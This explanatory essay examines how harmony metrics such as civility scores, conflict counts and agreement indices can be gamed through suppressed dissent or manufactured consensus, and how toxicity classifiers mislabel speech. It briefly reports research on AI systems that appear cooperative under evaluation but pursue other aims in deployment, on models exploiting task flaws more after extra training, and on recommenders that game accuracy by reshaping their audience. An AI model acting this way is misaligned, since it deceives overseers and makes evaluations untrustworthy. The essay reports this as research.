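# How Harmony Metrics Fail: Suppressed Conflict and Manufactured Consensus

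## What harmony metrics count and how optimizing them can fail

A harmony metric is any number that tracks how peaceful or united a group is. Most people who use one hope it reflects social cohesion, which means trust, belonging and willingness to cooperate across a group, including among people who disagree. Operators can't measure cohesion directly from server logs, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The proxy may improve because people treat one another better, or because dissent (open disagreement with a prevailing view, rule or authority) is no longer visible.

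### Three families of metric

Civility scores rate how politely people write. A newspaper might run every reader comment through a toxicity classifier, a model that scores how likely readers are to find a text rude or hostile, and publish the monthly average. The result depends heavily on the classifier and the cutoff the operator chooses. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rate politicians' tweets from 0 (civil) to 3 (extremely uncivil). About 22.4% of the tweets scored 1 or more, but only 5.1% scored 2 or more. Both shares rose over the years. When the researchers repeated the analysis with Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, they did not find the upward trend, and they attributed this to Perspective's known weaknesses across time and languages.

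Counts of conflict tally disagreements, reports or complaints. For example, a neighborhood forum's moderator might tell the residents' committee that reports fell from 30 last month to 12 this month. *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations* (2023) uses a more formal network measure, which combines disagreement (how far apart connected people's opinions are) and polarization (how widely opinions spread across the network). It also gives a commercial reason to keep conflict low, since too much contention can make a platform unattractive to users.

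Agreement scores measure how far people endorse the same thing. One example is the 85% support an employer announces after asking staff about a new office policy. For rankings of several options, *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) sets out an agreement index. The index is the average of |2*p* − 1| over all pairs of options, where *p* is the share of people who prefer one option in the pair to the other. An even split gives 0, an 80–20 split gives 0.6 and unanimity gives 1. The index cannot distinguish two opposed camps from a crowd with no pattern. If half a town ranks three plans A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly and the index is 0, as it would be if the rankings were scattered at random.

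Some agreement measures give extra weight to approval from people who usually disagree. Bridging-based ranking favors items with such approval. On X, users write and rate context notes through Community Notes, which shows a note only when raters who usually disagree both approve it. Even this kind of agreement on an item is a poor measure of affective polarization, which is dislike of the opposing political group rather than disagreement over policy.

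Researchers who proposed building such measures into platforms wanted to make conflict more constructive. Stray (2021), in *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize*, described the aim as "not suppressing or eliminating conflict" but improving how it is conducted. The framework in *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) adopts that aim and warns against reading it as a push toward a homogeneous center. Given this aim, optimizing such measures can fail in two ways. Conflict suppression lowers visible conflict without resolving or improving what caused it. Manufactured consensus is apparent agreement that comes from incentives, selection or faked participation and does not reflect what people think.

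### Goodhart's law

An inaccurate measure of a group may do little damage if it only describes the group, but it can do more when someone optimizes for it. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* (2020) describes how Facebook turned a social goal into an optimization target when it changed its News Feed in 2017–18. The goal was users' well-being, but Mark Zuckerberg told product teams to pursue "meaningful social interactions." A panel of thousands of users reported what they had found meaningful, and engineers built a model to predict such interactions. The ranking algorithm then promoted posts that the model predicted would lead to them. A related change to video cut time on Facebook by an estimated 50 million hours a day, so the new target changed behavior. Its effect on well-being is unknown because Facebook published no evaluation of that effect.

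Goodhart's law is the general warning that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, argued that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The familiar short version comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on auditing British universities, according to FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*.

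Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separated four mechanisms that go by this one name.

Regressional Goodhart happens when a metric equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. A company that rewards the ten calmest of its 500 discussion groups will reward some that merely had a quiet week. If luck accounts for half the variance in scores, and luck and true calmness both follow a bell curve, a group that scores 20 points calmer than average is truly only 10 points calmer on average. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat. Both can be right, since a statistician who knows how noisy the score is can discount extreme values even though the noise remains.

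Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization pushes a group beyond the range where people have observed the link between the metric and the goal. On ordinary forums, fewer insults may go with better conversation, but a forum may have no insults at all because nobody raises anything that matters.

In causal Goodhart, the operator's intervention breaks the link between the metric and the goal. Contented groups file few complaints, but an operator who hides the complaint button reduces complaints without making anyone more content. The same thing happens with learned scores in AI training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example that if informative answers tend to be long, a system that learns to pursue length will write longer answers that are no better.

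Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. A lobby group that learns a site promotes proposals with cross-party support can register fake accounts on both sides. Incentives can also make the operator's own staff the second party. A moderator whose bonus depends on low report counts may talk members out of reporting. Manheim and Garrabrant call such cases "cobra effects", after a possibly legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

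The adversary can also be an AI model. The 2022 work on reward models left adversarial Goodhart out of its experiments because its models were too weak for it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) treats it as a present concern, describing capable models that appear cooperative under evaluation but pursue other objectives in deployment. The paper also makes a more general point that applies to any harmony metric. The score summarizes a consequence of people's behavior, and when people respond to being optimized, the regularity that made the score informative disappears.

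Optimizing a proxy does not always do harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) presents a mathematical analysis in which the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. If extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors in the proxy, optimization keeps helping. As extreme errors become more common, further optimization becomes useless and then harmful. Harmony metrics seem vulnerable to this failure, because a policy that empties a forum produces an extreme error, an enormous drop in conflict with no gain in cohesion.

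A proxy is "unhackable" if no change of policy raises it while lowering the true goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two 2022 theorems by Skalse and colleagues about when such proxies exist. If the available policies form a sufficiently rich continuous set, the only unhackable proxies are trivial ones and ones equivalent to the true goal. If the set is finite, a useful unhackable proxy does exist, under a mild technical condition. Forums are messier than the formal environments in these proofs, but the results suggest that using a harmony score to choose among three comment-box designs is safer than letting software adjust hundreds of ranking weights to raise it. Even in the finite case, the theorem guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, and an operator would still have to find it.

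### Taking a conflict count apart

A conflict count can fall for several unrelated reasons, and splitting it into factors makes them visible. The breakdown here is an illustration with invented numbers:

> flagged conflict = users × encounters with opponents × rate of speaking up × hostile share × detection rate

Suppose a forum has 1,000 users, and each sees 2 posts a day from the other side of a local dispute and replies to 10% of them. That makes 200 replies a day. If 30% are hostile, and the forum's toxicity classifier catches 80% of those 60, it flags 48 exchanges a day.

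Halving any one factor gives 24.

| Factor that halves | What happened in life | Replies to opponents | Hostile replies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting point | 200 | 60 | 48 |
| Users: 1,000 to 500 | People leave | 100 | 30 | 24 |
| Encounters: 2 to 1 | The site keeps opponents apart | 100 | 30 | 24 |
| Speaking up: 10% to 5% | Dissenters fall silent | 100 | 30 | 24 |
| Hostile share: 30% to 15% | People argue more decently | 200 | 30 | 24 |
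| Detection: 80% to 40% | Hostility becomes coded | 200 | 60 | 24 |

An operator who looks only at the last column cannot tell which of these happened. More decent argument is the only one the operator clearly wanted. The others are not always bad, since somebody who leaves an abusive forum may be better off, but a drop from 48 to 24 is no evidence that relations between people improved.

Dividing the number of flagged replies by the total number of replies helps somewhat. This rate starts at 24% and stays there when people leave, lose contact with opponents or go quiet. It falls to 12% when people argue more decently, but also when they learn to disguise their hostility. The rate is unaffected by people leaving only if those people are typical, so it also falls if the angriest leave first.

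By the same arithmetic, a steady or rising count can mislead. If the number of users doubles but each is half as likely to speak up, the count stays at 48 flagged exchanges. If people who used to keep quiet start to answer back and the rate of speaking up rises from 10% to 20%, the count doubles to 96, even though the forum may be healthier.

Each of these routes has some counterpart outside the invented forum. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook removed during the Palestine-Israel conflict, argues that users who find moderation unfair may abandon a platform if switching is easy. Users could then split between rival platforms along political lines, and each side would know less about what the other thinks. The study does not measure whether this happens, but if it did, both platforms could report less conflict.

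People hide their views in two ways that affect different metrics. Self-censorship means withholding a view for fear of the consequences of stating it, which lowers a conflict count. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026), a study of X's switch to private likes, also counts altering what one says as self-censorship. Preference falsification, a term from the economist Timur Kuran, means publicly stating a preference one does not privately hold (Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definition). It raises an agreement score when a person says "yes" but means "no". A single real event can also change several factors at once. After a new national security law, Hong Kong Twitter users deleted or restricted accounts, removed old posts and moved away from sensitive topics, according to work cited in *Strategic Analysis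 of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025).

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) reports a small test relevant to coded hostility, using wording that people alter to evade moderation. Across 700 examples at five levels of disguise, language models became worse at both detecting and understanding the disguised terms as the disguise grew heavier, which somewhat limits the tactic. Language models filled every role in the test, and the paper did not test hate speech. Dog whistles avoid much of this loss of understanding because they are ordinary-looking phrases with a hostile meaning for insiders. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) describes them as notorious for evading toxicity detection.

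A large experiment at Twitter shows how hard the factors are to separate even with good data. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) studied 219,052 users who had drafted an offensive reply. A randomly chosen half saw a prompt asking them to reconsider before posting. Over six weeks, the prompted group sent 5.80 offensive replies per user, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 in the unprompted group. Users sent 69% of the prompted tweets unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%.

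A cancelled tweet lowers the rate of speaking up. A revised tweet may lower the hostile share, or only the detection rate, because the researchers used the same classifier to trigger the prompt and to count offensive replies afterwards. If a user reworded an insult until it scored below the classifier's threshold, the study would count that as an improvement. Katsaros and colleagues point out that total replies did not fall, and read this as a sign that the prompt left participation intact. That is probably broadly right, but the comparison is too coarse to detect a loss as small as the one cancellations could cause. Users in the prompted group drafted about two eligible tweets each, so cancellations removed at most about 0.2 replies per user. The groups averaged around 200 replies per user, and the difference between them had a standard error of 2.5.

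### Why an optimizer takes the cheap route

An optimizer is any procedure that tries changes and keeps the ones that improve a number. Because flagged conflict is a product, a 10% cut in any factor lowers it by 10%, but some factors are easier to cut than others. Getting a thousand people to argue more decently is slow and may not work, while showing them fewer posts from their opponents might take one change to a ranking weight. A procedure that keeps whatever lowers the count soonest will therefore tend to separate opponents, though nobody meant to silence anyone and nothing in the code refers to dissent.

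*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this problem in recommender systems. Suppose a company judges its recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can score better by predicting better, or by changing its audience until the people who remain are easier to predict. The designers wanted the first, but they didn't specify how the recommender should improve its score.

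The researchers built small tests to see when a learner takes the unintended route. In one, a program had to predict two random numbers. The best prediction for each was zero, but deliberately guessing wrong about one would make the other easier to predict later. Ordinary learning algorithms mostly did not exploit this. When the researchers added an outer loop that trained several learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best, the learners could fail at high rates, even though the performance measure was unchanged. In a simulated news recommender, the outer loop also made users' interests drift faster and further, and changed the user base more for the same level of performance.

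These were toy environments, and the researchers designed the news simulation so that the audience could change. Their remedy was to rotate learners between separate environments so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the small tests but failed in the news simulation. Still, the outer loop resembles ordinary practice, since a company that runs many versions of a feed for months and keeps the one with the fewest complaints is also selecting on long-run effects, including people leaving.

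More training can also make shortcuts more common. *SpecBench* (2026) cites a benchmark by Thaman in which further reinforcement learning raised the rate at which models exploited flaws in their tasks from 0.6% to 13.9%. That result is not about harmony metrics, but the same mechanism applies to any score that software can raise in an unintended way.

Rewarding disagreement instead can also fail. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) proposes a score for how well a chatbot surfaces real disagreement, but warns against training on it directly. A model trained that way could write "some say X, others say Y" where no real alternative exists, or refuse to update on good evidence to look principled.

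Operators can instead pair the main score with a guardrail metric, a second measure that must not worsen while the main one improves. In the invented forum, a rule that replies to opponents may not drop below 200 a day would block the gains from departure, separation and silence, but it would not catch coded hostility.

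## Deciding what social cohesion means before measuring it

To choose a guardrail metric, an operator has to know what the main score might damage, which requires deciding what the score is for. Writers on peace and democracy disagree about this, and some would welcome a result that others would call a failure.

In an invented case, residents argue on a town's online forum about how often the police stop young men on the east side. In January they have about 40 hostile exchanges a week about this. By June they have almost none, and the council wants to announce that relations in the town have improved. Each position implies different facts that the council should check before it does.

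### Peace as quiet and peace as justice

Johan Galtung's *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (1969) divides peace into two parts. Negative peace is the absence of personal violence, in which one person directly hurts another. Positive peace, which Galtung also called social justice, is the absence of structural violence, the harm people suffer because a society distributes power and resources unequally. Galtung was writing about violence, so his terms fit rude posts only loosely, but a count of hostile exchanges is closer to measuring negative peace than positive peace.

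Galtung thought an unjust arrangement could be very quiet, at least for a while, because the people at the bottom are isolated and in awe of those at the top. He compared the violence in such a society to a compressed spring in a mattress, which shows only when the mattress falls apart. A more equal arrangement might bring out conflicts that the hierarchy had kept hidden. On this view, people might argue more on the forum if east-side residents gained real influence over the police. Someone applying his test would need two facts that the forum's logs don't contain, namely whether officers still stop the same people as often and whether those people now have any say in it.

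Martin Luther King Jr. had drawn the same contrast six years earlier in *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), as George Washington University's *Negative and Positive Peace Framework* points out. He wrote the letter after police in Alabama arrested him for protesting against segregation. In it, he complained of white moderates who claimed to share his goal but rejected his methods and told Black Americans to wait for a better time. He wrote that they preferred the absence of tension to "a positive peace which is the presence of justice."

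King opposed violent tension but defended a "constructive, nonviolent" kind. He wanted sit-ins and marches to make a community that kept refusing to negotiate face the issue. A harmony metric that counts all tension as a loss would give such a campaign a bad score while it was working. In the forum, the tension served its purpose if the arguments died down after the council met the residents and changed its policy. But if the council never replied and the residents gave up, the June figure reflects the kind of peace King criticized.

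Justice is also hard to measure. Stefanie Kappler, who writes on peacebuilding, notes that positive peace raises the question of who has the authority to define a just society. Residents of the town disagree about what justice requires, and some think the stops are fair and keep them safe. If the council builds its own answer into the score, it takes a side. It could instead publish figures on stops and complaints next to the forum's numbers and let residents judge.

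### What conflict does for a group

The sociologist Lewis Coser argued in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956) that people who feel secure in a relationship are freer to quarrel, while those who fear that a quarrel would end it hold back. The absence of conflict is therefore poor evidence that a relationship is strong, even where there is no injustice. Coser also argued that many small conflicts can steady a society if they divide people along different lines. Neighbors who oppose each other over policing may be allies over a school closure, which gives them a reason not to become enemies. He saw more danger in rigid groups where grievances build up because they have no outlet.

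Coser reached these conclusions by reworking the ideas of an earlier sociologist, Georg Simmel, and did not test them on data. Still, they suggest a simple check. If the same residents keep arguing about parking and the school, in changing alliances, they probably haven't lost faith in the forum. If east-side residents have stopped posting about everything, their silence on policing looks much more worrying.

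### Agreement, contest and restraint

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave agreement a larger role. In his theory of communicative action, people who argue sincerely are trying to reach an understanding, and an agreement has authority when the better argument produced it. This requires that everyone affected may take part, anyone may question any claim, and nobody uses threats or power to get their way. An agreement score alone cannot show that a group met these conditions. If 90% of forum users now endorse the police policy, the council would still need to know whether the young men officers stop could speak, and whether arguments changed anyone's mind.

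Chantal Mouffe, a political theorist, thinks the ideal itself is mistaken because every consensus excludes somebody and opponents often have goals that no argument will reconcile. She thinks a democracy should turn enemies into adversaries and give citizens real alternatives to choose between. *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* quotes her description of adversaries as people who fight to win "while recognizing the right of their opponents to fight for theirs." Her test for the forum would be whether anyone still argues publicly for a different policy and has a chance of winning, perhaps at the next council election.

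Habermas and Mouffe would both reject a silence that a moderator imposed by banning the subject. They would disagree if residents had talked freely and all come to support a council's policy. Habermas's theory counts that as a success, while Mouffe's implies that the council should ask whose objections had dropped out of view. A designer who adopts an agreement score has in effect sided with Habermas, often without checking whether the discussion met his conditions.

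Defenders of civility norms care less about whether people agree than about whether they can keep talking. John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993) describes a moral, not legal, "duty of civility" under which citizens discussing fundamental political questions should offer reasons that others could reasonably accept, and should listen fairly. Rawls expected free people to go on disagreeing about religion and morality, and thought that only oppression could keep them all committed to one doctrine. He did not intend the duty to cover everyday discussion in clubs and associations, so a forum owner who invokes it is applying it more broadly than he did.

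Teresa Bejan asks for less in *Mere Civility* (2017). Her model is Roger Williams, the seventeenth-century founder of Rhode Island, who thought his neighbors' religions were false and told them so, but insisted on living and talking with them. Civility here is the minimum restraint needed to keep a conversation going, and people who despise each other can practice it. The silent forum resembles the contrasting version Bejan finds in Thomas Hobbes, in which people keep the peace by not voicing their disagreements.

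Restraint also has a practical use. In an interview with Hendrix (2021), *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?*, Stray said that it is hard to listen to someone hostile and suggested showing people the clearest and most civil arguments from the other side. That works only if somebody is still making those arguments, so the council should count civil exchanges about policing as well as hostile ones. If hostile exchanges fell from 40 a week to none while civil ones rose from 10 to 50, restraint worked as its defenders promise. If civil exchanges also fell to none, the two sides stopped discussing policing with each other.

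### Conflict transformation

Stray takes his aim from conflict transformation, a tradition in peacebuilding. In the interview, he contrasted it with conflict resolution, which tries to end a conflict. Conflict transformation treats conflict as a normal part of how societies change and tries to improve how people conduct it. Stray gave democracy as an example, since people vote instead of hitting each other with sticks. In a good argument, he said, people come to understand where they disagree and still respect each other. He also wanted a "just peace," an idea from studies of how wars should end. If the parties stop shooting but leave the underlying injustice in place, they are likely to fight again.

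*The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* distinguishes constructive conflict, which is about issues and between opponents who recognize each other's dignity, from destructive conflict, which is between people who dislike and dehumanize each other. The essay draws on Morton Deutsch, who observed in 1969 that destructive conflict often outlives its original causes. Deutsch also noticed that pressure for uniform opinion grows within each side as a conflict escalates. Rising agreement within a camp can therefore be a bad sign. If east-side residents once held mixed views of the police and now all say the same thing, their agreement score would go up while relations across the town got worse.

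*Bridging Systems* defines the goal of bridging as more mutual understanding and trust across divides, which makes room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. People can reach that goal without changing their minds about the issue, for example by learning that their opponents' values are closer to their own than they had assumed. Similarly, Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalism Across Divides* reports that offline dialogue projects generally do not try to change participants' political views. To apply this standard, the council would ask residents how they regard each other and test whether each side can state the other's position accurately. It would expect them to keep disagreeing about the stops.

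The aim of better conflict becomes harder to apply when one measure of it improves and another worsens. *Bridging Systems* cites a study of an intervention that reduced hostility between partisans but increased their support for partisan violence. Averaging the two results would hide the problem, and somebody has to decide which result matters more.

Conflict transformation also identifies problems that a platform cannot address. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) acknowledge that allocating attention does not address material sources of division such as economic inequality. *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* says that platforms are not equipped to judge which side is right and should not have the power to do so. That is a sensible limit on a company's power, but it means a platform could improve how people argue about the stops without any change to the stops.

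### Clyde's objection to optimizing for bridging

In *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* (2022), Austin Clyde, then a doctoral student in computer science, responded to an earlier working paper by Ovadya. He agreed that ranking by engagement harms democracy and that hatred between political groups needs a remedy. His main worry was over-optimization. A system scored on reducing division may soften or silence opposing views, and so treat pluralism as a problem to solve. He asked whether climate advocates should tone down alarming news because it divides people, and argued that extreme positions are sometimes necessary to move society forward.

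An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen in the town. A mother posts that officers have stopped her son nine times this year, and she calls for an inquiry. Her post wins approval from 90% of police critics but only 20% of police supporters. Another resident writes that everyone wants a safe town, and 60% of each group approve. If a post's score is its approval in the less favorable group, the mother's post gets 20 and the other resident's gets 60. Residents who want readers will learn to write posts like the second one. The council will then see fewer posts like the mother's, which may be the ones it most needs to read, even though nobody has deleted any.

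Clyde also objected to the way an algorithm would produce understanding. He compared it with mini-publics, in which a diverse group of citizens spends a few days discussing a political issue with a trained moderator and experts. He considers these democratic because people leave with opinions they can endorse on reflection, whether or not their views have converged. People who scroll through a ranked feed do not go through that process.

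*Bridging Systems* quotes Clyde's concern that bridging could interfere with processes a democracy may need. It replies that bridging, properly understood, involves valuing pluralism and productive conflict. An item has the approval of diverse groups if they react positively to it, even if they still disagree on substance. The paper recommends that operators use a broad set of metrics and judge them by whether understanding and trust improve. It also argues that critics should weigh the risks of bridging against those of existing ranking systems, which rarely receive the same scrutiny.

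This answers the charge that bridging is meant to produce uniformity. But Clyde was worried about what happens when software optimizes the score, which a statement of purpose does not constrain. The paper concedes much of this. It says that promoting puppy videos could raise diverse approval without improving political discussion, and that a shared prejudice against a minority could bridge left and right in an undesirable way. It leaves open when bridging is appropriate, and gives no rule for protecting a necessary warning that one side dislikes. The comparison with existing systems is fair, but the mother's post might well reach more people under engagement ranking.

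A later proposal by Thorburn, Glen Weyl, Audrey Tang and others partly fills this gap. *Can Social Media Bring Us Together?* (Iyer, 2025) describes the proposed system, which would favor what communities have in common but also give each relevant community a fair share of attention. It would label divisive posts and let readers open a summary of both sides. The mother's post could then stay in the feed with a label showing that the town disagrees about it. Iyer notes that more attention for bridging content may still leave less for contrarian views, and that nobody had tried the system in the real world.

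### How survey researchers define cohesion

Survey researchers have to write questions that measure cohesion, though *The social cohesion investment*, a study of integration programs during the COVID-19 pandemic, reports no consensus on one rigorous definition. Joseph Chan, Ho-Pong To and Elaine Chan proposed a widely used one in 2006, which *Associations of Social Cohesion and Socioeconomic Status with Health Behaviours* quotes in full. It describes cohesion as a state of affairs in which members of a society interact with trust, a sense of belonging and a willingness to take part and help others, and act accordingly. It covers both horizontal interactions, among people and groups, and vertical ones, between people and state institutions. The dispute about police stops involves both.

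*Disentangling the Relationship Between Social Protection and Social Cohesion* explains that Chan and his coauthors wanted a "thin" concept of cohesion that leaves out its causes, such as inequality, and its results, such as peace. If low inequality were part of the definition, researchers could not test whether inequality damages cohesion. *Social Protection and Social Cohesion in Times of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of Kenya, leaves out conflict for the same reason. The health study mentions a looser usage, in which cohesion means trust and the absence of social conflict. By that definition, the silent forum scores higher on one of the two parts, whatever caused the silence.

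The Commonwealth Secretariat drew a similar lesson for its research on small states, where the choice of definition would affect whether it could find any link between cohesion and social policy. The United Nations' *Social Cohesion*, written for national statistical offices, warns that an overly broad definition can lose its analytical value. But a thin definition leaves out justice, so a town could score well on cohesion while its police treat one neighborhood unfairly. A council that accepts King's argument would have to measure justice separately.

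Cohesion in this sense describes relations between people, and individual satisfaction scores can miss it. Suppose 70 of the forum's 100 users rate it 8 out of 10, and the other 30, all east-side residents, rate it 3. The average is 6.5. If those 30 leave, the average rises to 8, even though nobody's opinion has changed and the two sides of town have lost a place where they met.

A general trust question can miss a division between groups. Two towns might each have two equally large groups. In the first town, people trust half of their own group and half of the other. In the second, they trust 90% of their own group and 10% of the other. Average trust is 50% in both towns, so a survey has to ask about trust in each group separately to distinguish the towns.

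Feelings and behavior can also differ. In the first social cohesion survey in Hong Kong, Chan and Chan (2006) found that people felt cohesive toward one another but did not join organizations, give or help to the same degree. They also trusted the bodies that administer justice much more than the executive branch. A single cohesion score would have hidden both findings. The council could ask east-side residents both whether they feel they belong in the town and whether they would report a bad stop or come to a public meeting.

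### What to state before choosing a measure

A designer should write down five things before looking for a number. The examples are for the town forum.

- Which relationships the measure covers, such as those between east-side and west-side residents, and between residents and the police.
- What would count as success, in words that do not mention the score. For example, a resident who complains about a stop expects a fair hearing and gets one.
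- Which disagreements should survive. Residents should still be able to argue for fewer stops, or for more.
- Which facts from outside the forum could overturn a good score, such as police records of stops and complaints.
- Who chose these answers, and whether the people with the most to complain about took part.

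## Measuring civility without removing grievances

Suppose the council writes down its answers, and one of them is that people on the forum should be more civil. Its staff can't read every post, so it will probably use a toxicity classifier. But the mother who posted about officers stopping her son and the neighbor who abuses her for it may use many of the same words. If the classifier labels both posts toxic, the civility score goes up when either one disappears.

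### Building a toxicity classifier

Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017, is probably the best-documented example. Publishers and researchers sent it text and got back a score. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day, some from comment systems at the New York Times and Vox Media. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool and traced how each stage of its design affected the results.

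A developer starts by showing many comments to human raters and asking whether each is toxic. Jigsaw's published definition required a toxic comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and also likely to make people leave the discussion. But its instructions let raters apply the label when only one of these two conditions held, so a blunt complaint could count as toxic even if it kept everybody talking.

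Raters also disagree. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that survey participants who identified as LGBTQ+ had 1.64 times the odds of others of rating a comment as toxic, other things being equal. If another rater had a 50% chance of calling a comment toxic, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ rater would have a chance of about 62%. People who regularly saw others come under attack had lower odds of calling a comment toxic, possibly because they had grown used to it. When a developer averages the ratings, the result in some close cases therefore depends on who the raters were.

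Next, the developer trains a model on the rated comments, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions match the ratings as closely as possible. The model learns which words and phrases tend to go with high ratings, so if a word for a minority often appears in insults, the model can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic purely because it named an identity.

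The trained model gives any new text a score from 0 to 1. Jigsaw scaled Perspective's scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic. A score of 0.9 measured neither the share of people who would find a comment toxic nor how toxic it was. Suppose that 90% of the comments scoring 0.9 in such a collection are toxic. That score is then nine times as common among toxic comments as among harmless ones. On a forum where 5% of comments are toxic, harmless comments outnumber toxic ones 19 to 1, so for every 9 toxic comments with that score there would be 19 harmless ones. Only about 32% of the comments scoring 0.9 would be toxic.

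Finally, the operator picks a threshold and treats every post that scores above it as toxic. Researchers often used 0.7 or another threshold without reporting it. A better threshold cannot always make a classifier accurate. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on tweets by members of the US Congress, in which no threshold gave Perspective an F1 score above 0.33 against human judgments of political incivility. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are uncivil with the share of uncivil posts that the classifier flags, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

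### From a score to a removal

A forum can use the score when somebody posts. Discourse, which makes forum software, offered a Perspective plugin that checked posts on submission, warned the user and alerted moderators. It could also score old posts. Other operators might remove flagged posts automatically or hold them for review.

In a ranked feed, the score usually works as a penalty. An invented rule might be:

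> rank score = predicted interest − 0.5 × toxicity

If the mother's post has a predicted interest of 0.6 and a toxicity of 0.8, its rank score is 0.2. A parking notice with an interest of 0.3 and a toxicity of 0.1 scores 0.25 and appears above it. Because nobody has removed the mother's post, she isn't notified and has nothing to appeal. Such penalties can also do good. A field study described by Northwestern University (2026) found that a fairly simple redesign could reduce the amplification of toxic political posts without hurting users' overall experience.

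Once the score becomes a published target, its stability matters too. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored a widely used set of test prompts with a later version, around 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prompts. A council that plotted monthly civility across such an update would have seen a sudden improvement even if the comments were no more civil than before.

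### Perspective's closure and its replacements

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or extra capacity after February and offers no direct help with migration. An operator who still relies on Perspective should use the remaining weeks to score one sample of old posts with both Perspective and its successor, and keep the results. Otherwise, nobody will know whether a jump in scores in January came from a change in residents' posts or from the new software.

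Every replacement has drawbacks. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Its makers warn that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author meant. OpenAI's moderation service is free but has thirteen fixed categories, and the company can change the model without changing its name. With Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the operator writes the policy as an instruction to the model. This gives the council more control, but whoever edits the instruction also changes what counts as civil. Discourse staff recommend moving to the company's own plugin for general language models, which they describe as more flexible and cheaper.

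Switching to a language model may not get rid of Perspective's errors. Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) reported that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to help evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. If the filter wrongly removed a community's ordinary speech from the training data, the model had less chance to learn it. Testing the model with Perspective would then be unlikely to reveal the problem. It is unclear how much of this bias survives in current models, since their developers also train them on many other things.

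### Whose posts classifiers flag

Early evidence mostly concerned dialect. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that academic hate-speech classifiers over-flagged African American English. Mozilla's *AI trained to identify hate speech may actually end up amplifying racial bias* quotes a Vox report on research of this kind, in which leading models were 1.5 times more likely to flag tweets by African Americans and 2.2 times more likely to flag tweets in African American English. MIT Center for Civic Media's *Filtering Rudeness on Social Media* describes a feed filter built on Perspective that marked friendly posts as "very rude," including one that used "queen" to celebrate a woman.

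Classifiers also miss abuse. Perspective gave one abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. An operator with users in both languages could have wrongly reported that its Hindi speakers were more polite.

Tests find that the problem persists in newer systems, though in a different form. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) tested one traditional moderation service and four built for generative AI, using text about nine identity groups. The services were more likely to wrongly flag identity-related speech than other speech, and the reasons varied with stereotypes about the group. They were more likely to flag content about disability as relating to self-harm or health, and non-Christian content as violent or hateful. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Kezar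 and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models on 109 sentence templates in which LGBTQ+ people use reclaimed slurs without contempt, and found bias against gender-queer dialect.

Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes compared seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Perspective, on identical content. The Annenberg School for Communication reports that some systems flagged posts that others accepted, and that the disagreements were especially large for certain demographic groups. A single model could also flag negative remarks about one group much more readily than remarks about another, according to PsyPost's *AI hate speech detectors show major inconsistencies, new study reveals*. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so these gaps may have closed. But an operator has no reason to assume that they have, and changing vendors could change whose complaints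 are removed.

Bias against a particular subject is a more serious problem for a harmony metric than dialect bias, which affects posts on any subject. In *Won't you be my neighbor?*, a Stanford doctoral dissertation on neighborhood social media that drew on millions of posts, Cinoo Lee (2023) studied what happens when people tell their neighbors that they have experienced racism. Lee compared these posts with posts about bad experiences unrelated to race, which is a useful comparison because a classifier might flag any unhappy post. Both algorithms and people censored the accounts of racism more than the other posts.

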